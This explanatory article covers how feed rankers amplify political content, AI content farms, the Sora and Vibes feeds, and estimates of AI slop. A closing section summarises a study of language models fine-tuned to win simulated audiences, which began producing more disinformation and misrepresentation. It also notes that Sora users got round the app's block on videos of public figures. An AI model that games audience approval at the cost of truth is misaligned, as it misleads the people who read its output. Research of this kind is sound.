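Huszár and colleagues applied this to tweets from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, but in six of the seven countries the largest mainstream party of the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. Amplification in Canada was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant.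 Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that such rankers favor the extremes.

When the researchers looked at politicians individually, some had gained up to 400% in reach and others had lost reach, but the change no longer depended significantly on party. The two results are compatible because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and each politician reaches 10 people on the chronological feed, with no overlap. Ranking then doubles each politician's reach to 20. If the first party's politicians now reach the same 20 people, their party still reaches 20 and its amplification is 0%. If the other party's politicians reach different people, that party reaches 40 and its amplification is 100%. Whether the ranker seems fair could therefore depend on whether reach is measured for each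 politician or for the whole party.

The results depend partly on how news outlets are labelled. Huszár and colleagues also studied tweets that linked to American news outlets, using political ratings of the outlets from two organisations. With AllSides ratings, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and the right gained slightly more than the left. With Ad Fontes Media ratings, outlets on the partisan left gained relatively little, at 10.5%. The researchers endorsed neither set of ratings. They also could not say why the right gained more, though they mention that parties may use Twitter in different ways.

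### Why the baseline matters

Ordering posts by time favours whoever posts most often, so it is not neutral. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* makes this point about Facebook, where a purely chronological feed would mix friends' comments with every post from every group and page a user has joined. Users tolerate much of that material only because a ranker normally hides it.

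Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting American users to chronological feeds around the 2020 election. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the change raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. Relative to a chronological feed, Facebook's ranker therefore amplified incivility but reduced the reach of untrustworthy sources, which gives some support to both its critics and its defenders.

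Rankers also influence chronological feeds. People with a chronological feed see posts that their friends found on a ranked feed and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the true effect of ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranker may also have suggested the accounts a person follows.

Another possible baseline is what people say they want. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order on, among other things, what emotions the author expressed, whether a political tweet was hostile to the other side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

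The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings spread. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 SD is the step from the middle of the range to about the 59th percentile. Compared with the chronological feed:

- Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD.
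- They left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). Readers also felt angrier, sadder, more anxious and happier.
- Readers wanted to see tweets like them slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but the political ones less (0.18 SD).

Milli and colleagues cite internal tests in which Twitter found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. More time spent is therefore weak evidence that a ranker is giving people the political content they want. This is a reason to be cautious about Zuckerberg's reading of Instagram's figures.

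Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets they had rated as most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Twitter's ranker therefore amplified hostility, relative to what people say they want, mainly by showing them attacks on their own side. The third feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, and the ranker had picked half of them, so a feed that searched all of Twitter using stated preferences might look different.

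### Whether feeds change opinions

The studies by Huszár et al. and Milli et al. mainly show what rankers select. It is harder to find out whether that selection changes what people think in the longer run, and the evidence is much less consistent.

The Meta experiment, the largest test, covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December 2020 (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts. On Facebook, the share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how polarised people were, how much they knew about the election, or whether they voted.

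Related experiments during the same election, which Iyer also summarises, changed one part of the Facebook feed at a time. In one, researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. In another, they removed reshared posts and found no significant effect on polarisation. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports a further test, in which researchers cut about 70% of exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation and also detected no change in attitudes.

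These null results have limits. Three months may be too short to show an effect, and people on the chronological feed still saw posts their friends had found through ranked feeds. Meta also helped shape the research. Michael Wagner, the academic whose job was to observe the collaboration, thought the studies were rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

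*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to study X feeds without the platform's help. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored the political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

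The experiment ran in July and August 2024 with 1,256 American users. After three days without changes, the extension altered the treated participants' feeds for a week. For some, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. For others, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, chosen to suit the recipient's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

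Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group's, and those shown more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges from just above zero to more than four degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes with about three years of rising hostility between the American parties. The version later published in *Science* also reports changes of about two degrees in each direction, according to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works. Anger changed by about five points out of 100 in surveys placed inside the feed, but there was no difference in emotions in the survey after the experiment.

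Neither change had a significant effect on how much people used X, liked posts or shared them. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Milli and colleagues, by contrast, found that Twitter's ranker favoured angry tweets even among political ones. The two studies measured different qualities and took place more than a year apart, so both may be right. If Piccardi and colleagues are right, a ranker could make a feed more hostile just by showing more political posts.

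*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranker instead of changing its output. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could separately test the effects of starting and stopping use of the ranked feed.

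People who moved to the ranked feed became more engaged and somewhat more conservative in their opinions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25.2% against 19.6%) and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Moving to the ranked feed had no significant effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views barely changed.

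People who moved the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, showed no significant change in any of these opinions. This group was about three times as large, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the null result.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. X's ranker made posts by political activists more common (27.3% of the feed, against 21.5% in chronological order) and posts by news organisations much less common (11.3% against 26.7%). Of the people who started using the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. These followers would keep seeing such accounts after going back to a chronological feed. The researchers found that those chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

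If this explanation is right, much of the ranker's effect may already have been built into people's lists of friends and pages when Guess and colleagues switched it off in the Meta experiment. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed before the study may also differ from other users in ways that no survey recorded, such as a stronger wish to control what they see. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that this does not rule out such differences.

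All the experiments on Twitter and X described here predate the Grok-based ranker, and some predate changes in the platform's owner, staff and rules. However, Huszár and colleagues found a tilt to the right in 2020, two years before Musk bought the company.

### How much is the ranker's doing

Sceptics about algorithmic amplification argue that people mostly get what they look for, and much evidence supports them. Research reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many observers once believed that recommendations led ordinary viewers there step by step. Iyer reports that the pages and groups people choose to join on Facebook are more politically uniform than their circles of friends. Links to political news made up only about 4% of what American adults saw on Facebook during the 2020 election,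 which limits how far reordering the feed could change their politics. Exposure to untrustworthy sources was low for the average user and heavily concentrated in a minority.

The measured effects on attitudes are also small. Piccardi and colleagues moved feelings towards the other party by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, using an intervention designed to target the posts most likely to matter. Gauthier and colleagues tested a real ranker and found no effect on those feelings. These findings do not support blaming feed algorithms for most of the hostility between American parties.

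However, a ranker influences users' later choices, which weakens the defence that users choose what they see. In the X experiment, people chose to follow the conservative accounts, but fewer would have done so without the ranked feed. A study that counts everything from a followed account as the user's own preference therefore attributes some of the ranker's influence to the user.

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 144 articles, explains that a control group in a social network is never fully isolated, because its members are affected by what people in the treated group choose to do. Randomised experiments also cannot detect anything that happens equally to both groups, because they measure only the difference between them. If a newspaper writes angrier headlines because ranking systems promote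 them, readers with a chronological feed see those headlines too, so the comparison would show no effect even if the whole platform had changed.

There is strong evidence that ranking substantially changes what people see, but mixed evidence that it changes what they think. Its effects on what people think appear modest and depend on the platform, the content and the person.

### From human-made posts to generated ones

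The experiments took place between 2020 and 2024, and none compared machine-made posts with human-made ones. Huszár and colleagues studied politicians' tweets and links to news articles. The other experiments used the posts already in the feeds, regardless of what share was written by software.

The results about selection are the most likely to apply to generated content. A ranker that promotes angry posts because it predicts they will get more replies will also promote generated angry posts, as long as it makes the same prediction for them. Rankers that use a post's text and images should be more likely to do this than rankers that rely on its past engagement. But predictions also depend on connections between accounts, and a new account has no followers. Generated posts may therefore do worse on feeds built around followed accounts than on feeds that draw from the whole platform.

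The results about attitudes apply to generated content only under further assumptions. Viewers would have to react to a generated post much as they react to a similar one from a person. Someone who thinks software wrote a post might dismiss an insult that would have angered her if a neighbour had written it, or she might not care who wrote it. The lasting effect on X seems to have worked through accounts that people kept following, so it would carry over to machine-run accounts that gain loyal followers, but not obviously to a stream of unconnected videos.

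Part of the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues comes closest to what a generator could do, because it added posts to people's feeds instead of only reordering them. Participants in this part got an average of about 11 extra hostile posts a day, and half got fewer than six. The researchers had to find these among existing posts. An operator with a generator could write new ones for each reader, but the experiment did not test whether those would affect readers as much.

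Generators also expose a weakness in how researchers measure amplification. Suppose that 6% of people with a ranked feed and 4% with a chronological feed see some type of post on a given day, so amplification is 50%. Generators then flood the platform with posts of this type, and the figures rise to 12% and 8%. Twice as many people now see them, but amplification is still 50%, because the ratio doesn't change when growth in supply raises both figures by the same proportion.

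When amplification is measured as a ratio against a chronological feed, it cannot be calculated for a video made for one viewer, because no chronological feed would have contained the video and the baseline is zero. A researcher would need another comparison, such as what the same person would have watched if the generator had been switched off.

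## Content farms and feeds made wholly by AI

Generated content now reaches ranked feeds under two main business arrangements. In the first, a content farm generates items and uploads them to another company's platform, which ranks them and pays the farm. In the second, one company owns the generator, the ranker and the feed, as Meta does with Vibes and OpenAI does with the Sora app.

### How a farm learns from what it earns

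A farm's operator picks a theme, generates a batch of videos and uploads them. The ranker shows each video to some viewers, then shows the ones that do well to many more. The platform pays according to views, and the operator makes more videos like those that earned money. He can rent an ordinary generator and steer it with prompts instead of retraining it, as the boot shop did with its muddy hillsides.

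A Facebook account called America's Honor is a recent example of what content farms produce. It began posting in July 2026 and had more than 113,000 followers by early October, according to *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026). In one video, an AI-generated American soldier opens with "Wait, don't scroll", which Wilkins calls a common greeting in the genre. He talks about what his death would do to his mother, then asks viewers who support veterans to follow the account.

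The script raises measures that a ranker can record. The opening line adds a few seconds of watch time, and the request at the end brings in followers. Those followers give the account an audience for its next video, which removes the main handicap of a new account.

Followers are not income, and operators have little reason to publish their accounts. Some simple arithmetic still shows how the business can work when nearly every video fails. Let c be the cost of making one video, q the share of videos that take off, and R the payment for each one that does. A batch of N videos then earns:

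profit = N · (q · R − c)

A farm breaks even when q = c / R, where q is the share of its videos that become popular, c is the cost of making each video, and R is the payment for a popular one. Suppose a platform pays $100 for each popular video and nothing for the rest. To break even, someone who puts $40 worth of work into each video needs two in five to become popular, while a farm that spends 50 cents on each needs only one in 200.

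If 1% of the farm's videos succeed, a batch of 1,000 that costs $500 brings in $1,000, for a profit of $500. If the operator then imitates the ten that succeeded and the success rate rises to 2%, the next batch brings in $2,000 at the same cost, and the profit triples to $1,500. A free generator would only have raised the profit to $1,000 at the old success rate. Once generation is this cheap, the operator gains most from getting better at predicting what the ranker will promote.

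The formula leaves out the effect on viewers. To find the ten successes in the first batch, the ranker must show people the 990 failures. If it drops each failure after 300 views, that makes 297,000 views of videos that did badly even by the ranker's own measure. Payment thresholds like TikTok's also favour operators who can afford to keep uploading until a video meets them.

Some farms save effort by copying other people's posts. Tangermann's *Facebook AI Slop Has Grown So Dark* describes an AI-run Facebook account that took history posts by the screenwriter Scott Collette and gave them new captions. Collette retaliated by feeding the account what he called "poison pills", and its followers had "meltdowns" in the comments. A careful editor would probably have caught these, so it seems nobody was checking the posts before they went out.

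Fake responses can also help a farm's videos spread. *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, by the video-editing software company Kapwing, describes a counting lesson for small children in which Sesame Street characters count cookies and the numbers do not match. The comments are full of short, meaningless strings of letters, which Kapwing says boost the video's visibility. A ranker that promotes videos based on comments will count these too, unless the platform filters them out.

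Even genuine responses can mislead a ranker, because someone who watches a video to the end in disbelief produces the same watch time as someone who enjoys it. Jagjit Chawla, a vice president of product at Facebook, told CNET in 2025 that if a user is interested in an AI-generated item, the algorithm will learn over time that she likes that kind of content, and will show her less if she signals that it is not for her. Tangermann objects that people who watch in horror end up being shown more of the same. One of his examples is a 50-second video in which a kitten dives into a meat grinder and its parents unknowingly eat it.

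### What became of Sora and Vibes

Meta and OpenAI launched their all-AI feeds within days of each other. Meta launched Vibes in the United States in late September 2025, inside the app for its AI assistant. OpenAI released its Sora app on 30 September, along with a new video model (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), OpenAI wanted some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Meta.

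People still make several decisions in these feeds. On Vibes, users write a prompt or remix somebody else's clip, and can change the visuals and add music before they post. According to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI video feed "Vibes" in Europe*, the feed learns over time what each user likes. Users therefore make the same decisions as ordinary creators on a ranked feed, and Vibes isn't closed as long as they look at their clips before posting.

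Audience response can influence what gets made even if Meta never trains the generator on it. The ranker promotes a clip, thousands of people see it, and some of them remix it. The ranker then has more clips of that kind to choose from.

Sora's most prominent feature let people scan their faces, generate realistic videos of themselves and allow others to use their likeness. iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025 and fell to about 1.1 million by February. Users spent an estimated $2.1 million in the app over its lifetime, mostly to generate more videos. The fall in downloads shows a decline in new interest, but not how many people were still watching.

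OpenAI also had trouble controlling what people made. The app was supposed to block videos of public figures who had not agreed to appear, but users easily got around this. Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter and Robin Williams's daughter publicly asked people to stop making videos of their fathers. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after families and an actors' union protested.

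On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, and its website says the product has been unavailable since 26 April. Disney had offered to invest $1 billion and license its characters for use in Sora, but that deal also collapsed, apparently before any money changed hands. OpenAI's announcement gave no reason for the closure. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes it to the amount of computing power Sora used. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) describes it as part of a wider effort to drop "side quests" before a stock market listing. The two explanations are compatible, since a product that earned $2.1 million in six months was an obvious one to close if computing power was scarce.

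The Sora model may return without the feed. In October 2026 PYMNTS relayed a report by The Information, based on one source, that OpenAI was discussing access to Sora with a start-up that makes AI video for filmmakers. Bill Peebles, one of the start-up's founders, used to lead research on Sora.

Meta has kept investing in Vibes, but its figures don't measure how many people watch the feed. Thurrott's *Meta AI App Brings its ‘Vibes’ Feed of AI-Generated Videos* reports that when Vibes reached Europe, Meta said media generation in the Meta AI app had risen more than tenfold since the American launch. Meta later said that content generation in the app had tripled in the fourth quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Social Media Today called this comparison a little misleading, because people had no simple way to make such videos in the app before Vibes. Both figures also count items made,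 which can include clips that nobody except their maker watches.

In February 2026 Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico, citing "strong early traction". Kumari (2026), in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*, notes that the company gave no exact usage numbers. Meta did say that people send many of the videos directly to friends. It planned to test subscriptions that would let users generate a limited amount of video for free and charge them for more. An undated Meta help page says that Vibes apps and websites "are not yet available everywhere", so Meta seems to have kept the separate app after its first test but not released it in every country.

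### Plans for a feed generated for each viewer

Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta's apps to go further than Vibes. When the company reported its 2025 results in January 2026, he said today's recommendation systems were at an early stage. According to Infobae, he said the apps would soon have an AI that understood users, showed them great content and could generate personalised content for them. The AI would also arrange the feed partly around each person's goals.

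This was a plan, and the systems Meta has described since then do less. Vibes ranks clips that users made for a general audience. The improvement in Instagram sessions that Zuckerberg reported in July 2026 came from better recommendations of posts. Meta released two new generators that month, Muse Image and Muse Video. *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* says that Muse Image "draws on Instagram for social context", which brings generation closer to the data a personal feed would need. But the generators follow a user's instructions, which is a different task from deciding, unasked, what she should watch next.

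Cost is one likely obstacle. If generating a video costs 50 cents, as in the farm example, and each view earns half a cent from advertising, the video needs 100 views to break even. A farm can spread its costs over the hundreds of thousands of views that a successful video gets, but a video made for one person gets one view and loses 49.5 cents. At these invented prices, generation would have to become 100 times cheaper for a feed of such videos to break even.

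Advertisements are a more promising place to start because a single sale can be worth far more than a view, and assembling an ad from a seller's pictures and prices is much cheaper than generating a video. This may help explain why Meta's plans to assemble items separately for each viewer are furthest along in catalogue advertising.

At least one start-up says it already generates video for individual viewers. Jay Dang, chief executive of Kaon AI, told PYMNTS that its platform makes new video in real time, building a story world around the user's interests and choices. His argument for it is the same as the one for GeneRec, but he says Kaon avoids algorithmic recommendation entirely. However, Kaon's generator still has to choose what each user sees next.

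### How much AI content people see

There are three ways to measure how much of a platform's content is AI-generated, and they can give very different results. The table shows a hypothetical platform that receives 1,000 videos in a day.

| | Generated | Made by people | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos uploaded | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Average views per video | 100 | 1,000 | |
| Total views | 70,000 | 300,000 | 19% |
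| Average seconds watched per view | 5 | 15 | |
| Total seconds watched | 350,000 | 4,500,000 | 7% |

A journalist could accurately report the generated share as 70%, 19% or 7%. The order could be reversed if the ranker favoured generated videos or people watched them for longer.

In the best-known recent test, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account in May 2026 and classified the first 500 videos shown in its "For You" feed. It counted 294, or 59%, as AI slop. An earlier test with a new YouTube account found 104 out of 500 Shorts, or 21%. TikTok's rate was almost three times YouTube's. One heading in Kapwing's report, however, gives TikTok's rate as "One in Three".

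All 500 videos came from one account, and TikTok adjusts its feed to what a user does, so the error could be larger than the roughly four percentage points either way expected from 500 independent random draws. Somebody who pauses over a strange clip to decide whether it is slop may cause TikTok to show more like it. Kapwing describes its method as scrolling through the feed and recording what appeared, and gives no rule for how long to stay on each video. Repeating the test on many accounts, with the same viewing time for every video, would give a better estimate.

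A new account also differs from an established one. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of TikTok, found that the feed responds to users' signals about what they want. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to reject a topic, though the option is hard to find in the app. When accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. Viewers might see far fewer generated videos than Kapwing's account did if they keep rejecting them, or more if they linger on them.

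The definition of slop adds to the uncertainty. Kapwing describes slop as careless, low-quality content, but its reviewers counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, as well as low-quality compilations with clearly machine-written scripts and voices. The count therefore includes careful work that looks artificial, and it misses careless work if it looks real. Chloe VS History, a channel whose AI presenter is easily mistaken for a person, is hard to classify. Its maker, Jonathan Laramy, criticises competitors for historical mistakes, and viewers have criticised his channel for the same fault.

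The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* points out that the company also has a commercial interest in human-made video. It calls the method transparent but subjective, and notes that TikTok had not publicly disputed the findings. The figure may still be right, but a single test by a company with a stake in the result cannot establish what most TikTok users see.

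Kapwing also sorted 10,742 videos featured on the pages of popular TikTok tags. The generated share varied enormously by subject:

- Children's videos had the highest share, at 57.4% of 2,000. Under the tag for children's cartoons, 97 of the 100 videos were slop.
- Science and education (35.0%), health (33.8%) and history (33.5%) came next.
- Fitness, music and fashion were all below 2%.

According to the report's introduction, nearly 60% of the videos served to new users and children are slop. But the figure for children comes from these tag pages rather than a child's feed, so it describes what a child could find under those tags. The differences between subjects are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves, since the same reviewers applied the same definition throughout. These differences suggest that a platform-wide average would hide a serious problem for parents of small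 children and overstate the problem for people who follow fashion.

TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, according to Kapwing. This figure is closer to a count of uploads. We cannot turn it into a share without the total number of videos on TikTok, and a labelled video is not necessarily slop. Neither TikTok's count nor Kapwing's tests measure time watched, which would best show how much attention goes to generated content. Platforms already record watch time for their rankers, so they could publish the total for generated videos if they can identify enough of them.

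### Restricting slop while promoting the tools

Most large platforms now restrict generated content in some way. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, lists measures that affect a farm's business at different points:

- *Payment.* YouTube has limited what people can earn from AI-generated copies of other creators' work, and X has done the same for AI deepfakes.
- *Ranking.* Snapchat announced that it would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of public short videos.
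- *Enforcement.* Reddit has stepped up action against AI-generated spam, and LinkedIn lets users report AI slop in comments.
- *Viewers' choices.* Pinterest lets people limit the AI content in their feeds, and TikTok has expanded its labels and its efforts to educate users.

Measures aimed at payment or ranking could badly hurt farms without catching every video. In the invented example, the farm made a $500 profit on each batch when 1% of its videos took off. Halving either the payment or the success rate would eliminate that profit. But the rules Hutchinson describes are narrower. A worthless video that copies nobody's work and impersonates nobody would escape the payment rules at YouTube and X. Snapchat's rule applies only to wholly generated videos, so an operator might avoid it by adding a few seconds of ordinary footage.

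The same companies also encourage people to use AI. Tubefilter remarks that it is hard to claim to be cracking down on slop while investing heavily in generative AI. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, called fighting slop a "top priority" for 2026, and YouTube has banned some slop channels. TikTok lets users reduce how much AI content they see, but it also introduced AI-generated video summaries, which it began to scale back in May 2026 after users noticed bizarre mistakes. One summary described the dancer Charli D'Amelio as a "collection of various blueberries with different toppings".

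Meta is in the most awkward position because it runs a feed made entirely of generated video. Fortune (2026) reports that when Meta launched its Muse models in July 2026, it also let people use AI to alter photos that others had posted publicly on Instagram. Instagram has since let users opt out of these remixes and removed an option to generate images of other people by mentioning their profiles.

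The two policies are easier to reconcile if platforms object mainly to content that costs them money or drives viewers away, rather than to all AI-generated content. A content farm collects payments for videos that may annoy viewers, while a user who makes a clip with Meta's tools gives Meta free material for its feed and may later pay for a subscription. Hutchinson thinks platforms have overestimated how much people want AI features, and he expects a social platform to eventually ban all AI-generated content.

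## What competition for attention does to content

A content farm that doesn't adjust to how its videos perform still changes what people see, because it gives the ranker more to choose from. The top video out of 1,000 will have more of whatever the score rewards than the top video out of ten.

### The best of ten and the best of a thousand

Suppose the ranker gives each item a score:

score = value + bait

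Value is the good an item does the viewer. Bait is anything that raises engagement without benefiting her, such as an alarming caption. We assume that the two are independent and that each follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for value and 2 for bait. These numbers are invented, but they fit a feed in which items differ more in bait than in value.

The variances add, so the score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24. A fifth of the variance comes from value and four fifths from bait, and on average the winner's score divides in the same proportions. If m(n) is the expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve, the winner should have:

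value = m(n) / √5 and bait = 4 · m(n) / √5

| Items to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's value | Winner's bait | Value if the ranker could pick on value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 3.24 |

Viewers gain from the larger supply here, but less than they could. An editor who read only ten items but judged their value perfectly would do slightly better (1.54) than the ranker does with 1,000 (1.45).

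The conclusion changes if bait does harm. Suppose each unit of bait reduces an item's value to the viewer by h units. The winner is then worth (1 − 4h) · m(n) / √5 more to her than an average item, which is negative once h exceeds a quarter. Above that point, the extra supply that helped her before makes her worse off. At h = 0.5, the winner among ten items leaves her 0.69 worse off than an average item would, and the winner among 1,000 leaves her 1.45 worse off.

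Adding items can lower the expected value of the winner if the added items are worse on average. Suppose 1,000 generated items compete with ten made by people, and the generated items' average value is one unit lower. The highest-scoring generated item has an expected score of 6.25, against 3.44 for the highest-scoring human-made item, so it usually wins. But its expected value is 0.45, compared with 0.69 for the winner when only the human-made items compete.

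Real bait may have heavy tails, which means that a few items have far more of it than they would under a bell curve. Suppose one item in 100 has an extra 20 units of bait because it shows a faked disaster. A batch of ten has about a 10% chance of including a fake. A batch of 1,000 almost certainly includes several, and one of them wins. The ranker is in effect choosing among about ten fakes, so the winner's value falls from 1.45 to about 0.7 while its bait rises to about 23. Under some heavy-tailed distributions, such as a power law, the winner's expected value falls to the average as the pool grows.

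This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that once people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure. With bell curves, the score remains useful but overstates how good the winner is. With heavy enough tails, a very high score is almost no evidence of value.

### Training models to win an audience

Selection alone does not change the generator, but if the generator also trains on the winners, everything it makes may shift towards bait. El and Zou (2025) tested this in simulation in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

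The experiments used two small open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts asked for persuasive text that stayed faithful to the source.

For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, then played 20 audience members, who each commented on both versions and chose one. Some of these audience members were film characters. El and Zou print two examples, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

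They compared two ways of learning from the choices:

- *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce the version that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. The losing version is thrown away.
- *Text feedback* does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments.

Both methods minimise versions of one formula, averaged over the training examples:

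−log π(winner | source) − λ · Σᵢ log π(commentᵢ | source, both versions)

Here π is the probability the model gives to a text, and the sum runs over the 20 audience members. Rejection fine-tuning sets λ to 0, and text feedback sets it to 1. Neither method includes a drift penalty like the one Meta used for AdLlama. Each training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so almost any company could afford to do the same.

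El and Zou then tested the trained models against the originals on another 1,024 sources per task. The gains were modest. The largest was for Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of contests after training with text feedback (50% would be a tie). Qwen's sales pitches barely improved.

Finally, a larger model, GPT-4o, checked every text for one or two kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of texts it flagged.

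| What the judge flagged | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
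| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The best-known result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. That change is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of this size, but more than 95% of the posts still contained no disinformation. Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The other rates all rose under both methods, though some changes involve very few texts. Qwen's misrepresentations, for example, went from about 9 pitches to 13 or 15. El and Zou averaged three runs of the judge, which shows how consistent the judge is but not how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

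Two of the three headline comparisons in the abstract also combine results from different models or methods. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama with text feedback and the disinformation figure from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. In sales, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% rise in deception from Llama with text feedback. The general pattern in the table doesn't depend on these pairings, but they don't show how much disinformation or deception accompanied a given gain.

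### What the judge counted

"Disinformation" has a narrower meaning here than usual. The judge flagged any number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. For example, one article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80. This test would miss a false claim without a number, and it would flag a correct figure from outside the source. The test for populism looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which may be divisive without being false.

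Human annotators agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled texts. Agreement was lowest for encouragement of unsafe acts, at 16 of 20.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, and on average populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%. But disinformation in speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 77.4% with text feedback but fell by 11.9% with rejection fine-tuning.

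Another reading of the social media result is that training on the audience's comments may have pulled both models towards a similar disinformation rate, raising Qwen's and lowering Llama's. Before training, the rates ranged from 1.66% to 7.78%. After text feedback, Qwen's was 4.79% with each audience, and Llama's was 5.53% with one and 5.66% with the other. Four numbers are too few to establish this, but it would explain why the two models moved in opposite directions.

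### Simulated audiences and real ones

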